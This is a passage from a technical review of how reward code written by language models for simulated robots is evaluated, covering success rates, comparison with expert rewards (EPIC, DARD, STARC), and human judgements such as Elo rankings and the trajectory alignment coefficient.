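The notation `[:2]` keeps only the two horizontal coordinates, so the check ignores the box's height and the robot's hands, posture and force. Because the run ends on success, a thrown box can pass while it is still in the air above the target. Eureka's robot learned to throw the box, which, according to the simulator's code, is 80 cm wide but weighs only 2.6 kg.

The prompts for both RDA and Eureka give GPT-5 this success condition and an instruction to write a reward that maximises the likelihood of success. The first RDA program printed for this task gives a bonus of 8.0 for success and has 11 other terms, worth at most 1.10 per step in total. Of that, 0.30 depends on the hands, with 0.15 for hand contact and 0.15 for pushing at a good speed. A robot that never uses its hands therefore loses at most 0.30 per step and can still get the whole success bonus.

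This program also shares the cabinet function's fault of rewarding a robot more for stopping short than for finishing. A robot that leans on the box just outside the target still collects roughly 0.3 per step for being in the right place and keeping still, even with no credit for its hands or upright posture. At the study's discount factor of 0.98, that adds up to about 15 over a long run, while pushing the box over the line earns a little more than 8 and ends the run. The success check would expose this fault, because such a robot never succeeds, but it would not detect a robot that pushes the box over the line with its chest.

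RDA's robots did push with their chests. At one stage of the search, every run succeeded but the alignment rating was only 0.30, because the robot moved the box by leaning its torso against it. GPT-5's analysis of one run noted that the hands made only weak and uneven contact, and concluded that the rewards for moving the box outweighed the reward for using the hands. It reworded the subtask to require both palms flat on the box throughout the push, and changed the code. These are the central lines, slightly simplified:

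```python
bilateral_contact = min(left_contact, right_contact)
reward_box_forward = box_forward_raw * bilateral_contact
reward_progress = progress_raw * bilateral_contact
```

Multiplying by `bilateral_contact` means that moving the box earns no reward unless both hands are in place. The term uses the minimum of the two hands' contact scores, so scores of 0.8 and 0 give 0, whereas an average would give 0.4. GPT-5 also raised the weight on hand contact and lowered the weight on forward speed. Over the following rounds, the alignment rating rose to 0.68 while success stayed at 1.0, so the success rate did not reflect the improvement.

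The new code still only approximates the instruction. It calculates "contact" from the position of each hand, not from touch, so a hand hovering 10 cm behind the centre of the box scores higher (0.60) than a palm pressed flat against the box 15 cm to one side of the centre (0.46).

How bad the earlier behaviour was also depends on the wording of the instruction. Lee and colleagues give a shorter version that asks the robot to stand behind the package, maintain contact and push it to the goal. A robot leaning on the package with its chest arguably does all of that. This is clearly wrong only under the longer version, which mentions both hands.

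### Where the study's numbers disagree

The text and figures of Lee and colleagues' paper conflict in several places. In the text, the first full success on the package task comes after the second round and the alignment of 0.68 comes at the fourth, but a figure caption gives the first and fifth rounds. For human-written rewards on HumanoidBench, the text reports an alignment of 0.25 and a success rate of 0.08, while the figures show 0.16 and 0.05 for dense rewards and 0.07 and 0.00 for sparse ones. The figures are probably correct here, because their values match the averages of the single-task results. Another caption reports that the human-written reward succeeded on the package task, but the detailed results list its success as 0.00.

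The reported alignment scores also don't match the description of how they were calculated. Lee and colleagues say they divided the average rating by 5, but the lowest rating is 1, so no score could fall below 0.2. They report several lower scores, including zeros, so they may instead have subtracted 1 from the average and divided by 4. Every alignment score for a single task is also a multiple of 1/24 after rounding, which is very unlikely for averages of 60 ratings. Six ratings per task would produce this pattern, and so would taking the median for each seed. None of these conflicts changes the order of RDA and Eureka, but the alignment scores may rest on less data than the description implies.

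### Which part of RDA made the difference?

To find out, Lee and colleagues added RDA's components to Eureka one at a time. They averaged the results over the package task and PlugCharger, in which a robot arm must insert a charger into a socket.

| System | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| With training resumed from the previous round's best policy | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| With visual analysis of the runs | 0.82 | 0.83 |
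| With subtasks (full RDA) | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Visual analysis accounts for nearly all of the gain in alignment. It also raised success, so looking at the behaviour is useful even to a designer who cares only about reaching the goal. In one example from the charger task, the arm held the charger in front of the socket without pushing it in, and GPT-5 explained that the rewards for being close had levelled off, leaving little incentive to finish. However, the visual scores in RDA also decide which program wins each round, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of better advice from the effect of a different selection rule.

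The evidence for subtasks is weaker. The test had only six searches, three seeds for each of two tasks, so one search could account for the rise from 0.83 to 1.00. In the main results, the full system's success on the same two tasks averages only 0.84. The main experiment used four programs per round for the charger task, while the subtask test may have used eight. The number of programs affects the results. In a separate test on these two tasks, going from one program per round to eight raised success from 0.20 to 1.00 and alignment from 0.46 to 0.84.

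### The case for success rates

A success check takes very little compute and always gives the same answer for the same trajectory. A designer can apply it to thousands of runs and easily calculate the uncertainty in the success rate. For example, a success rate of 90% over 100 independent runs has a standard error of 3 percentage points. By contrast, an alignment rating in Lee and colleagues' study takes 20 queries per policy, with up to 50 images each, and can be badly wrong, as it apparently was on basketball.

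On short tasks, success was also a good guide to alignment. Both measures ranked the four kinds of reward in the same order on ManiSkill, and Eureka's two scores were within 0.13 of each other on 9 of the 12 tasks. The clearest exception is a task where the arm must stand a peg upright. Eureka's robots succeeded every time but had an alignment rating of only 0.46, while RDA's robots also succeeded every time and had a rating of 1.00.

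Lee and colleagues attribute the wider gap on HumanoidBench to longer and more complex tasks, but the instructions may be just as important. ManiSkill supplies its own task descriptions, and the one printed for the charger task is to pick up the charger and insert it, which is little more than the success check requires. HumanoidBench has no written descriptions, so Lee and colleagues wrote them, and their package instruction adds requirements about hands, balance and force that the benchmark's check doesn't cover. Success and alignment should agree when the instruction describes only an outcome, however long the task is, but they can differ when it also describes how to achieve that outcome.

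Research on robots that learn from human demonstrations instead of reward code points to the same limits. *RoboEval* (Wang, Ung et al., 2025) compared five kinds of policy on eight two-armed tasks, using measures such as smoothness, path length and collisions. The policy with the highest success rate was also the best in only 34 of 104 comparisons on other measures (33%), not far above the 20% expected if success were unrelated to them. On a box-packing task, two policies succeeded in 54% and 48% of runs, but the second moved with a quarter of the jerkiness and took much shorter paths.

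Measures of quality can mislead when reported without a success rate. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared policies using only their successful runs of a task in which a robot hands over a microphone. The policy with the most efficient successes completed the task 44% of the time, while two others completed it 98% and 100% of the time. A policy that succeeds only in easy situations can score well on this kind of comparison because its failures are left out.

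### Checks that cover more than the goal

A designer who wants to keep the advantages of a fixed check can write more fixed checks. *SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) lists what an ordinary success rate leaves out: how narrowly the robot succeeded, whether a slightly different threshold would change the result, whether the robot broke other requirements, and whether the success lasted. Their tool monitors requirements written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time.

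Each requirement gets a score that is positive if the robot meets it and negative if it doesn't, and its size shows by how much. For the package task, the requirement that the box be within 0.1 m of the target would have the score 0.1 − distance. A box 2 cm away scores 0.08, and one 11 cm away scores −0.01. If a requirement must hold throughout a period, its score is the lowest value in that period. If several requirements must all hold, the overall score is the lowest of their scores.

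A second requirement could be that both hands stay on the box during the push. The robot that used its chest would then fail, even with the box on target. In one of Mensah and Kress-Gazit's examples, a robot has to put a bowl in a drawer and close the drawer while every contact force on the robot stays below 140 newtons. Graded scores can also reduce the amount of testing needed, since a pass or fail gives little information about each run. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that more informative measures reduce the number of trials needed to compare two policies reliably.

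These scores are as repeatable as a success rate, and they cover how the robot behaves as well as the outcome. But someone has to think of each requirement first. For example, a designer who didn't foresee a robot pushing a box with its chest would have had no reason to write a requirement about its hands.

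## What does comparison with an expert-written reward show?

Many reinforcement learning benchmarks come with a dense reward that a researcher wrote and tuned by hand. Evaluators can compare generated reward code with it either by training a policy on each reward and seeing which policy does the task better, or by comparing the two reward functions directly. The two methods can give opposite results, because a reward that looks nothing like the expert's may produce a better policy, while a reward that differs in a single detail may produce a useless policy.

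### Scoring a policy against the expert's

The fitness functions in Ma and colleagues' experiments use different units, such as distance covered for a running robot and time for a balanced pole. To put some of these tasks on one scale, they calculate a human-normalised score:

score = (Method − Sparse) / |Human − Sparse|

Each term is the fitness of policies trained on one reward: the generated reward for Method, the expert's for Human, and the fitness function itself for Sparse. If policies reach a fitness of 2 with the sparse reward, 6 with the expert's and 8 with the generated one, the score is (8 − 2)/|6 − 2| = 1.5. A score of 0 means the generated reward performs as well as the sparse one, and a score of 1 means it performs as well as the expert's, provided that the expert's reward beats the sparse one.

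Without that condition, the formula can produce misleading scores. If the sparse reward reaches 6, the expert's 2 and the generated one 5, the score is −0.25, although the generated reward beat the expert's by 3. The score also becomes very large when the expert's reward barely differs from the sparse one in fitness. One of Eureka's rewards for opening a cabinet scored 11.98. Fitness on that task is a yes-or-no check, so its average lies between 0 and 1, and a score that high is possible only if the averages for the expert's reward and the sparse reward were within 0.083 of each other. The score therefore reflects a weak expert reward as much as a strong generated one. Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. Without the limit, a single result like this would raise an average over 29 tasks by 0.31.

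Eureka reports that its rewards beat expert-written ones on 83% of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. In the detailed results, its rewards matched or exceeded the expert's on all 9 tasks from one benchmark and 15 of 20 from the other. That is 24 of 29 tasks, or 83%, so the reported win rate apparently includes ties.

Ma and colleagues used learning settings that the benchmarks' developers had tuned to make the human rewards work well, which should favour the experts. But the settings also helped Eureka, because its search chose programs by training with them and could find rewards that suited them, while nobody revised the experts' rewards during the experiment.

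Some later comparisons used stronger baselines. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, 3 of 10 searches produced a better racing agent than the expert-built GT Sophy. In *Text2Touch*, Field, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared generated rewards with a carefully tuned human reward for a robot hand that rotates an object while holding it up. They scored each policy by the number of rotations it completed before 30 seconds ran out or the hand lost control. In simulation, the best policy trained on the human reward made 4.92 full rotations per run, and the best one trained on a reward written by Gemini 1.5 Flash made 5.48.

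With Gemini's reward, the hand turned the object about 26% faster than with the human reward but lost control sooner. Its runs lasted 24.1 seconds on average, against 27.2 with the human reward. A designer who cared mainly about a secure grip might prefer the human reward's policy, at least in simulation. Field and colleagues report that on the physical hand, the generated rewards improved both speed and stability.

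### Correlating two reward functions

A language model might score well by reproducing a human reward from its training data in slightly different code. To check for this, Ma and colleagues computed both a Eureka reward and the expert's reward at every step of a training run that used the Eureka reward, then calculated the Pearson correlation between the two. The correlation is 1 if the two rewards rise together in a straight line, −1 if one falls in a straight line as the other rises, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

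Most of Eureka's rewards were only weakly correlated with the experts', and the correlation was lower on harder tasks. In a few cases, the correlation was negative although the policy was much better. Ma and colleagues conclude that Eureka can discover design principles that run counter to human intuition. Field and colleagues found correlations of 0.30 to 0.47 for their best generated rewards, which used 5 to 12 simulator variables, while the human reward used 66.

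One of their examples has a simpler explanation. The task is to turn an object to a target orientation, and the generated reward has a correlation of −0.26 with the expert-written one and a human-normalised score of 1.45. The simulator stores an orientation as four numbers, and reversing all four signs gives the same orientation. The code multiplies each of the object's numbers by the matching number for the target and adds the products to get q. It then computes a rotation term of exp(−0.5 × min(q, 1 − q)), which takes the following values.

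| Angle between object and target | Term when q is positive or zero | Term when q is negative or zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.65 |
| 120° | 0.78 | 1.28 |
| 180° | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When q is positive, this term gives the same reward to an object half a turn away from the target as to one that matches it exactly. It can also give the same orientation either 1.00 or 1.65, depending on the signs. When q is negative, the term is highest at the target, which may be why training worked. But this error probably contributes to the low correlation. It did not show up in the policy's performance, which was better than that of the expert's policy.

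Even when both programs are correct, a low correlation doesn't show that they reward different behaviour. Suppose one reward gives 1 at every step that ends with the cabinet door open, and another gives 1 for opening the door, −1 for closing it and 0 otherwise. In a run of 100 steps, a robot leaves the door closed for 50 steps, opens it, and holds it open for the other 49. The correlation between the rewards over this run is only 0.10, yet they rank all policies identically if the run continues indefinitely, because they differ only by scale and potential-based shaping.

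### Removing the shaping first

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) solves this problem with a measure called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It puts both rewards into a standard form that removes shaping, correlates the results, and converts the correlation into a distance.

To remove the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), EPIC uses the average reward m(s) for moves from state s to randomly chosen states, and the average M of m(s) over all states. The standard form is

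C(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM

Shaping lowers m(s) by Φ(s), apart from a constant, so subtracting m(s) cancels the −Φ(s) in the shaped reward, and adding γm(s′) cancels the γΦ(s′). The last term cancels the remaining constant. In the full version, m(s) is also an average over actions, but the two door rewards don't depend on the action.

With γ = 0.9 and equal weight on the two states, the reward based on changes has m(closed) = (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, m(open) = (−1 + 0)/2 = −0.5, and M = 0. Its standard form for opening the door is 1 + 0.9 × (−0.5) − 0.5 = 0.05. The other entries are calculated the same way.

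| Move | Reward for an open door | Reward for changes | Standard form, open door | Standard form, changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed to closed | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| Closed to open | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Open to closed | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| Open to open | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The last two columns differ only by a factor of 10, so their correlation ρ is 1. The EPIC distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

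which is 0 here. It would be 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

Comparing rewards in this way can reveal differences that don't show up in trained policies. Gleave and colleagues describe two rewards for a small grid world that have the same best policy as long as every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy for one of them takes a longer route, with a penalty of 1, to avoid falling off a cliff, which has a penalty of 4. The two rewards would look equivalent if judged by policies trained without slipping, but the EPIC distance between the rewards is 0.27.

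Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance limits regret, which is the return lost under one reward by following the best policy for the other:

regret ≤ 16 × K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ measures the size of the rewards. K is at least 1, and larger if the moves sampled for the correlation underrepresent those the best policies make. The limit is loose. With γ = 0.99 and a reward that is always 1 or −1, returns range from −100 to 100, so they can differ by at most 200. Even with K = 1, the limit is at least 1,600 × D, so it guarantees nothing once the distance D exceeds 0.125.

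The distance predicted performance well in a maze task. Two learned rewards with distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward produced policies nearly as good as those trained on the true reward, with returns of −5.5 and −5.6 against −5.2. Two others, at distances of 0.57 and 0.78, produced policies with returns of −27 and −31.

Gleave and colleagues then built a reward to defeat the measure. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gives more reward than the real goal does. Policies trained on it performed badly, with a return of −30, yet its distance from the true reward was only 0.017 on moves from a randomly acting agent and 0.00005 on moves from an expert policy, because neither often went near the spot. With a mixture of the two policies, which covered more of the maze, the distance rose to 0.40. Reward code that matches an expert's on ordinary behaviour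 may likewise contain a loophole that shows up only when a policy is trained on it.

### Impossible moves and stronger guarantees

To calculate m(s), EPIC pairs each state with randomly chosen next states, including ones that the agent could never reach in one step. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The data used to learn a reward contain no such moves, so the value it assigns to them is arbitrary. Reward code can have the same problem if, for instance, it calculates speed from the change in position. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) adds that calculating EPIC exactly requires every possible transition, which is feasible only in small environments.

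Wulfe and colleagues propose the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which draws next states from a model of how the environment behaves. They tested it on a reward that matched a shaped version of the true reward for possible moves and gave random noise for impossible ones. In a navigation task, this reward's DARD distance from the true reward was 0, but its EPIC distance was 0.64, even though policies trained on that reward did well. On a robot-arm task, DARD correctly ranked a learned reward with a return of 82 as closer to the true reward than one with a return of 33, while EPIC put the lower-return reward slightly closer.

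Shaping doesn't affect DARD, just as it doesn't affect EPIC, but Wulfe and colleagues don't prove any limit on regret for DARD. They found that it works poorly when all the moves available from a state earn nearly the same reward, because small errors dominate the comparison. Their example is a robot with short time steps and a smooth reward such as negative distance to the goal, and a lot of dense reward code is similar.

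STARC, from Skalse and colleagues, is a family of distances with stronger guarantees. It removes differences due to shaping and also differences in how a reward is spread over an action's possible outcomes. Suppose pulling a stuck door works half the time. A reward of 2 for each successful pull and a reward of 1 for every pull have the same expected value, so they rank all policies identically. The STARC distance between them is zero, but the EPIC distance is above zero.

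One version starts from any fixed policy, such as acting at random, and calculates V(s), the expected return from each state under that policy. It replaces the reward for an action with the average, over the action's possible outcomes, of

R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s)

Dividing the result by its overall size removes differences of scale. The distance is then the size of the remaining difference between the two rewards.

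A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues also prove that the distance bounds worst-case regret from above and below. They measure regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst attainable returns, which is more informative than comparing it with the size of the rewards, as EPIC's guarantee does. If attainable returns run from 100 to 101, a loss of 0.9 is small relative to the rewards but is 90% of the largest possible loss. Any other distance with both guarantees can differ from STARC only by bounded factors.

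In small random environments, Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards and measured how strongly each distance correlated with regret. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the version of STARC described above. But the theory assumes finitely many states and actions, and sampling errors are serious in continuous environments. On a simulated robot arm, the estimated STARC distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, although the true distance is 0. The estimates still put five rewards in the expected order, so they may be more useful for ranking candidates than for judging one on its own.

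### Does the expert deserve to be the standard?

The 2025 survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends measuring distances between reward functions when data with ground-truth rewards is available, because this doesn't require training policies. For reward code, the closest thing to ground truth is usually an expert's reward, which may itself be wrong.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, observed 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly PhD students, designing a reward for a simple grid world. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to avoid hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one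 for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

A reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise would have expressed the task exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Yet 97% of participants added shaping. Booth and colleagues computed a near-optimal policy for each submitted reward, so that bad training would not be mistaken for a bad reward, and checked whether that policy performed the task as well as the policy for the exact reward. The share of rewards that passed was 83% when food and water were in adjacent corners but only 47% when they were as far apart as possible, so 53% of participants failed to write a reward that encoded the task.

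The most common cause was judging each state on its own merits. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and being both was worst, and chose these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1.0 |

This reward ranks states sensibly, but the best policy under it is to stand at the water and drink forever, for about 0.3 per step. In the smaller of the study's two grids, food can be nine steps from the water. An agent that sets out for it has only a 0.9⁹ = 39% chance of arriving before it gets thirsty, and it then walks back at −1 per step. This fault, reward flooding, is also common in model-written code.

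Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final one worked at least in the easy layouts, Booth and colleagues also found that 15 (68%) had overfitted their reward to their choice of algorithm and settings. The study trained agents on every reward each person had tried, using three standard algorithms, and counted a case as overfitting if an earlier reward beat the final one by at least 20,000 under any of the three. This threshold is low, because 20,000 over 5,000 training runs averages only 4 extra steps without hunger out of 200 in each run. But some gaps were much larger. With an algorithm called DDQN, one participant's earlier reward scored 138,092 and the final one scored 1,031.

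A larger experiment by Booth and colleagues supports the finding. They trained agents on 5,196 rewards, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8, and ranked the rewards by task performance each time. The rank correlation was 0.07, so the rewards that worked best with one discount factor were hardly more likely than others to work well with the other. For 107 rewards that participants had written, the rank correlation between performance with PPO and with DDQN was −0.04. Eureka's rewards outperformed expert-written ones in training with PPO, and that result might not hold for another algorithm.

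The study covers one artificial task and people working for an hour, so it may underestimate experts who spend months on a reward. But published rewards have similar faults. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* describes a review of papers on autonomous driving. Nine of the rewards could be tested on a car that crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked, and seven gave the crash a higher return. For example, a reward of 1 for each stretch of progress and −1 for a crash gives 4 − 1 = 3 to a car that crashes after four stretches, and 0 to the parked car.

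Ma and colleagues print an expert's reward for the kettle task that also has a visible fault. It subtracts the fingertips' total distance from each handle, and has a term for bringing the spout near the bucket:

```python
pour = 0.0
if right_hand_dist < 0.7 and left_hand_dist < 0.7:
    pour = 0.5 - 2 * distance(spout, bucket_handle)
reward = 1 + pour - right_hand_dist - left_hand_dist
```

The pouring term is negative whenever the spout is more than 0.25 from the bucket's handle. At a distance of 0.4, it lowers the reward by 0.3 once both hands are close enough to switch it on, so the robot gets a higher reward by keeping one hand slightly away. In the training run that Ma and colleagues print, the left hand's total distance averaged 0.88, above the threshold of 0.7. Policies trained on this reward succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 91% for those trained on GPT-4's revision of it.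 Ma and colleagues suggest that experts are good at identifying which variables matter but less skilled at combining them into a reward.

### What closeness, distance and victory imply

If the true STARC distance between generated code and an expert's reward is zero, the generated code is as faithful as the expert's. A language model that reproduced the drink-forever reward would therefore get a distance of zero from it. A small estimated distance is weaker evidence of equal faithfulness, since the two rewards may differ on behaviour missing from the sample.

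A large distance between the two rewards, once shaping and scale are removed, indicates that they rank some behaviours differently, but it doesn't show which reward is right. For example, a faithful reward for the kettle task would have to differ from the expert's. A designer can find out which reward is at fault by looking for two trajectories that the rewards rank in opposite orders and deciding which trajectory is better. Knox calls searching for such mismatches between a reward and human preferences the most powerful method he knows for finding faults in a reward.

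If generated reward code outperforms an expert's, it is more useful for training with the algorithm tested, as measured by the fitness function used. This result means little if the expert's reward was poor, as on HumanoidBench, where the human-written dense rewards succeeded in only 5% of runs. It also does not show that the code is faithful to the task description, because the code with the faulty rotation term outperformed the expert's reward even though it ranked some orientations wrongly.

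## What do people's judgements of the behaviour show?

People can judge a trained robot by watching what it does, even when no expert has written a reward for the task. Xie and colleagues did this for six tasks they devised for two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant. GPT-4 wrote the reward code from the instruction alone. The researchers then watched recordings of 100 runs per task and agreed among themselves which had succeeded.

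| Robot | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Move forward | 100% |
| Hopper | Front flip | 99% |
| Hopper | Back flip | 100% |
| Ant | Move forward | 94% |
| Ant | Lie down | 98% |
| Ant | Wave a leg | 95% |

The judges knew the instruction and were assessing their own system. This hardly matters for a back flip, because almost any viewer would agree on whether the robot turned over in the air. The judges could be more generous about waving a leg, since the instruction doesn't specify how high or how often. They also reached their verdicts by discussion, so the verdicts don't show how often they disagreed at first.

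A human success rate can miss ambiguity in the instruction, as the task of lying down shows. An Ant can lie on its belly or on its back, and the instruction didn't specify which. The user's preference became clear only after they watched the trained robot. They replied that "the Ant's torso should be top down, not bottom up", and GPT-4 wrote new code that produced the posture they wanted. Taken literally, "top down" and "bottom up" describe the same position, so the correction was ambiguous too.

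Both the 98% success rate and the rejected posture came from code written without feedback. The judges therefore seem to have accepted either posture as lying down, which is a reasonable reading of the instruction but not what the user had in mind. People's judgements draw directly on intent only when they judge by what they want, not when they score recordings against the instruction.

People who watch the behaviour can also help to repair a reward. Xie and colleagues tested this on a task where a robot arm stacks one cube on another. The people giving feedback, again the authors, saw only the video and the learning curve. Two rounds of their comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% when GPT-4 had been given an example of expert code for another task. The gains were smaller without the example, because GPT-4's first attempt was worse.

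### Ranking policies by comparison

Judging only success or failure misses much of what matters in tasks such as driving, where two cars may both arrive but one drives much better. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) therefore asks people to compare policies in pairs. GPT-4 produces 16 reward functions per generation for seven generations, either by changing one term of an earlier function or by combining terms from two. Each function is used to train a policy. Evaluators watch 30- to 40-second videos of two policies and choose the better one or declare a tie. They also tick boxes for what was good and what needs work, and GPT-4 receives this feedback when it revises the function.

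Ten evaluators per generation judged 20 pairs each. The system turns their choices into scores with the Elo method used in chess. Every policy starts at 1500, and after each comparison the score of policy A changes as follows:

expected result = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

new score of A = old score of A + 32 × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. If two policies with scores of 1500 are compared, the expected result is 0.5, so the winner's score rises to 1516 and the loser's falls to 1484. The scores change more when the lower-scored policy wins.

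For the final ranking, Hazra and colleagues recruited new evaluators and paired the best policies from each method. Eureka appears twice, once with the same kind of human feedback and once with its usual automatic feedback. REvolve also has an automatic version, which selects rewards with a human-written fitness function.

| Policy | Driving | Humanoid running | Hand opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
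| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve, human feedback | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, automatic feedback | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka, human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, automatic feedback | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert-written reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

On driving, REvolve leads the expert-written reward by 178 points, which corresponds to winning about 74% of comparisons. The human driver leads REvolve by only 11 points, which corresponds to winning 52%. One comparison between two evenly matched policies changes the gap between them by 32 points, so one more vote could have put REvolve ahead of the human driver.

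The evaluators were volunteers, which makes this better evidence than authors' verdicts on their own system. Because the final group took no part in the search, the result doesn't just reflect the tastes of the people who guided it. But the description of the procedure leaves out whether evaluators knew which method had trained which policy. This matters little during the search, when all the candidates come from one system, but in the final ranking an evaluator who knew might have favoured the new method.

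Scores on the human-written fitness functions support the evaluators' judgements. Both systems did better with human feedback than with automatic feedback, even though the automatic versions had used those same functions to select rewards. The experiment used only two random seeds and doesn't separate the effect of people's choices from that of their comments.

Elo scores are also purely relative. The best of six unsafe drivers would still rank first, and its score wouldn't show that it was unsafe.

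### Testing the reward function itself

A ranking of trained policies can't show whether bad code or bad training put a policy last. The trajectory alignment coefficient (TAC) avoids this problem by comparing a person's ranking of recorded runs directly with the reward code's. *Analyzing Reward Functions via Trajectory Alignment*, an early account of the method, used it to measure how often rewards designed by people are misaligned. Muslimani and colleagues give the full definition, which is a standard statistic called Kendall's tau-b:

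TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that only the reward ties, and Y is the number that only the person ties. The person doesn't have to compare every pair.

For the self-driving car whose reward ranks risky driving above staying parked, one of the six pairs is reversed and there are no ties. P is 5 and Q is 1, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/√(6 × 6) = 0.67.

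Raising the crash penalty from 50 to anything above 90 would correct the reward and bring the coefficient to 1. At exactly 90, risky driving would have an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0, the same as parking. The reversed pair would then be tied, and the coefficient would rise to 5/√(6 × 5) = 0.91.

Every reversed pair counts equally, however serious the mistake. Suppose another reward gives −1 for a safe journey, 0 for parking and −50 for a crash. Risky driving then has an expected return of −5.9. This reward also reverses just one pair, the safe journey and the parked car, so it too scores 0.67. But a car trained on it would never leave its parking space, while a car trained well on the first reward would drive safely to its destination.

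### When shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged

Muslimani and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping leaves rankings unchanged if the two behaviours in every compared pair share the same distribution of starting states. The coefficient depends only on rankings, so under that condition shaping leaves it unchanged too. For this reason, all the runs in their experiment start from the same square, with food and water in fixed places.

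The proof assumes endless runs, but recordings are finite. Shaping adds γᵀΦ(s_T) to the return of a clip that stops after T steps in state s_T. If the potential is the cabinet door's angle, shaping raises the return of a clip that stops with the door half open relative to one that stops with it closed. Similarly, adding a positive constant to every reward is harmless in endless runs but favours longer runs when some end earlier than others. An evaluator who takes short clips from longer recordings could therefore give different scores to two equally faithful rewards.

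### Why the recordings have to vary

The coefficient can reveal a fault only if one of the recordings triggers it. For example, the cabinet function gives a robot more reward for holding the door at 79 degrees than for opening it. Suppose a person ranks three recordings, in which the robot opens the door quickly, reaches the handle without pulling it, or stays where it is. The function ranks them in the same order, so the coefficient is 1. If a recording of a robot holding the door at 79 degrees is added, the person would put it second but the function would put it first, and the coefficient would drop to 0.67.

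Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing different kinds of runs, for example by recording agents at several stages of training. In their own experiment, they used four runs each from agents that did badly, moderately and well in the Hungry-Thirsty grid world. Booth and colleagues had found that most participants failed to write a correct reward for the hardest layout of this grid world.

To see how many runs are enough, they scored 54 reward functions using small sets of runs and a set of 1,200, then measured how similarly the two sets of scores ranked the functions. This rank correlation ranges from −1 to 1, like the coefficient.

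| Runs in the set | Average correlation with 1,200 runs |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.98 |
| 500 | 0.99 |

A correlation of 0.83 means that 12 runs put about 91% of pairs of reward functions in the same order as 1,200 runs did, ignoring ties. This is encouraging because a person can rank 12 runs in one sitting. But this grid world has only 16 squares and two needs, and in Gran Turismo the coefficient predicted training results comfortably better than chance only after about 100 preferences.

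### Does the coefficient help people choose?

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people who had reinforcement learning experience. Each participant saw 12 recordings ranked by a "domain expert", then chose between two reward functions in a series of rounds. They saw only the functions in some rounds, the functions and their coefficients in others, and in the rest also a plot of how the rankings differed. A choice counted as correct if agents trained on the chosen function did the task better than agents trained on the other.

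| Information | Correct choices | Reported workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| With the coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| With the coefficient and plot | 95% | 1.83 |

One of the choices shows why reading the functions isn't enough. The two functions differ only in the reward for being hungry but not thirsty, which is 0 in one and 1.5 in the other. Agents trained on the first averaged 31.6 on the task's metric, while those trained on the second averaged 1.2, probably because earning 1.5 per step made it worthwhile to stand at the water and drink.

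However, Muslimani and colleagues generated the ranking of the recordings from the task's metric, the number of steps without hunger, rather than from an expert's judgement. They used the same metric to decide which choices were correct, so participants could do well by picking the function with the higher coefficient. The study therefore shows that the coefficient carries information about training results when the ranking is perfect, but not how well it works with rankings that people give.

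The choices were also easier than a designer's choice between two reasonable programs, because in 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on one function scored below 2 while agents trained on the other scored between 30 and 52. Participants seemed to decide faster with the coefficient, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the times don't include ranking the recordings.

### Writing the weights from scratch

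Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, replaced the artificial ranking with human judgements and gave participants a harder job. The task is Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft must touch down between two flags. One author watched 148 pairs of video clips, without scores or other figures, and picked the better clip in each. Eleven practitioners watched 15 of the pairs, then set the weights of eight reward terms to match the author's preferences.

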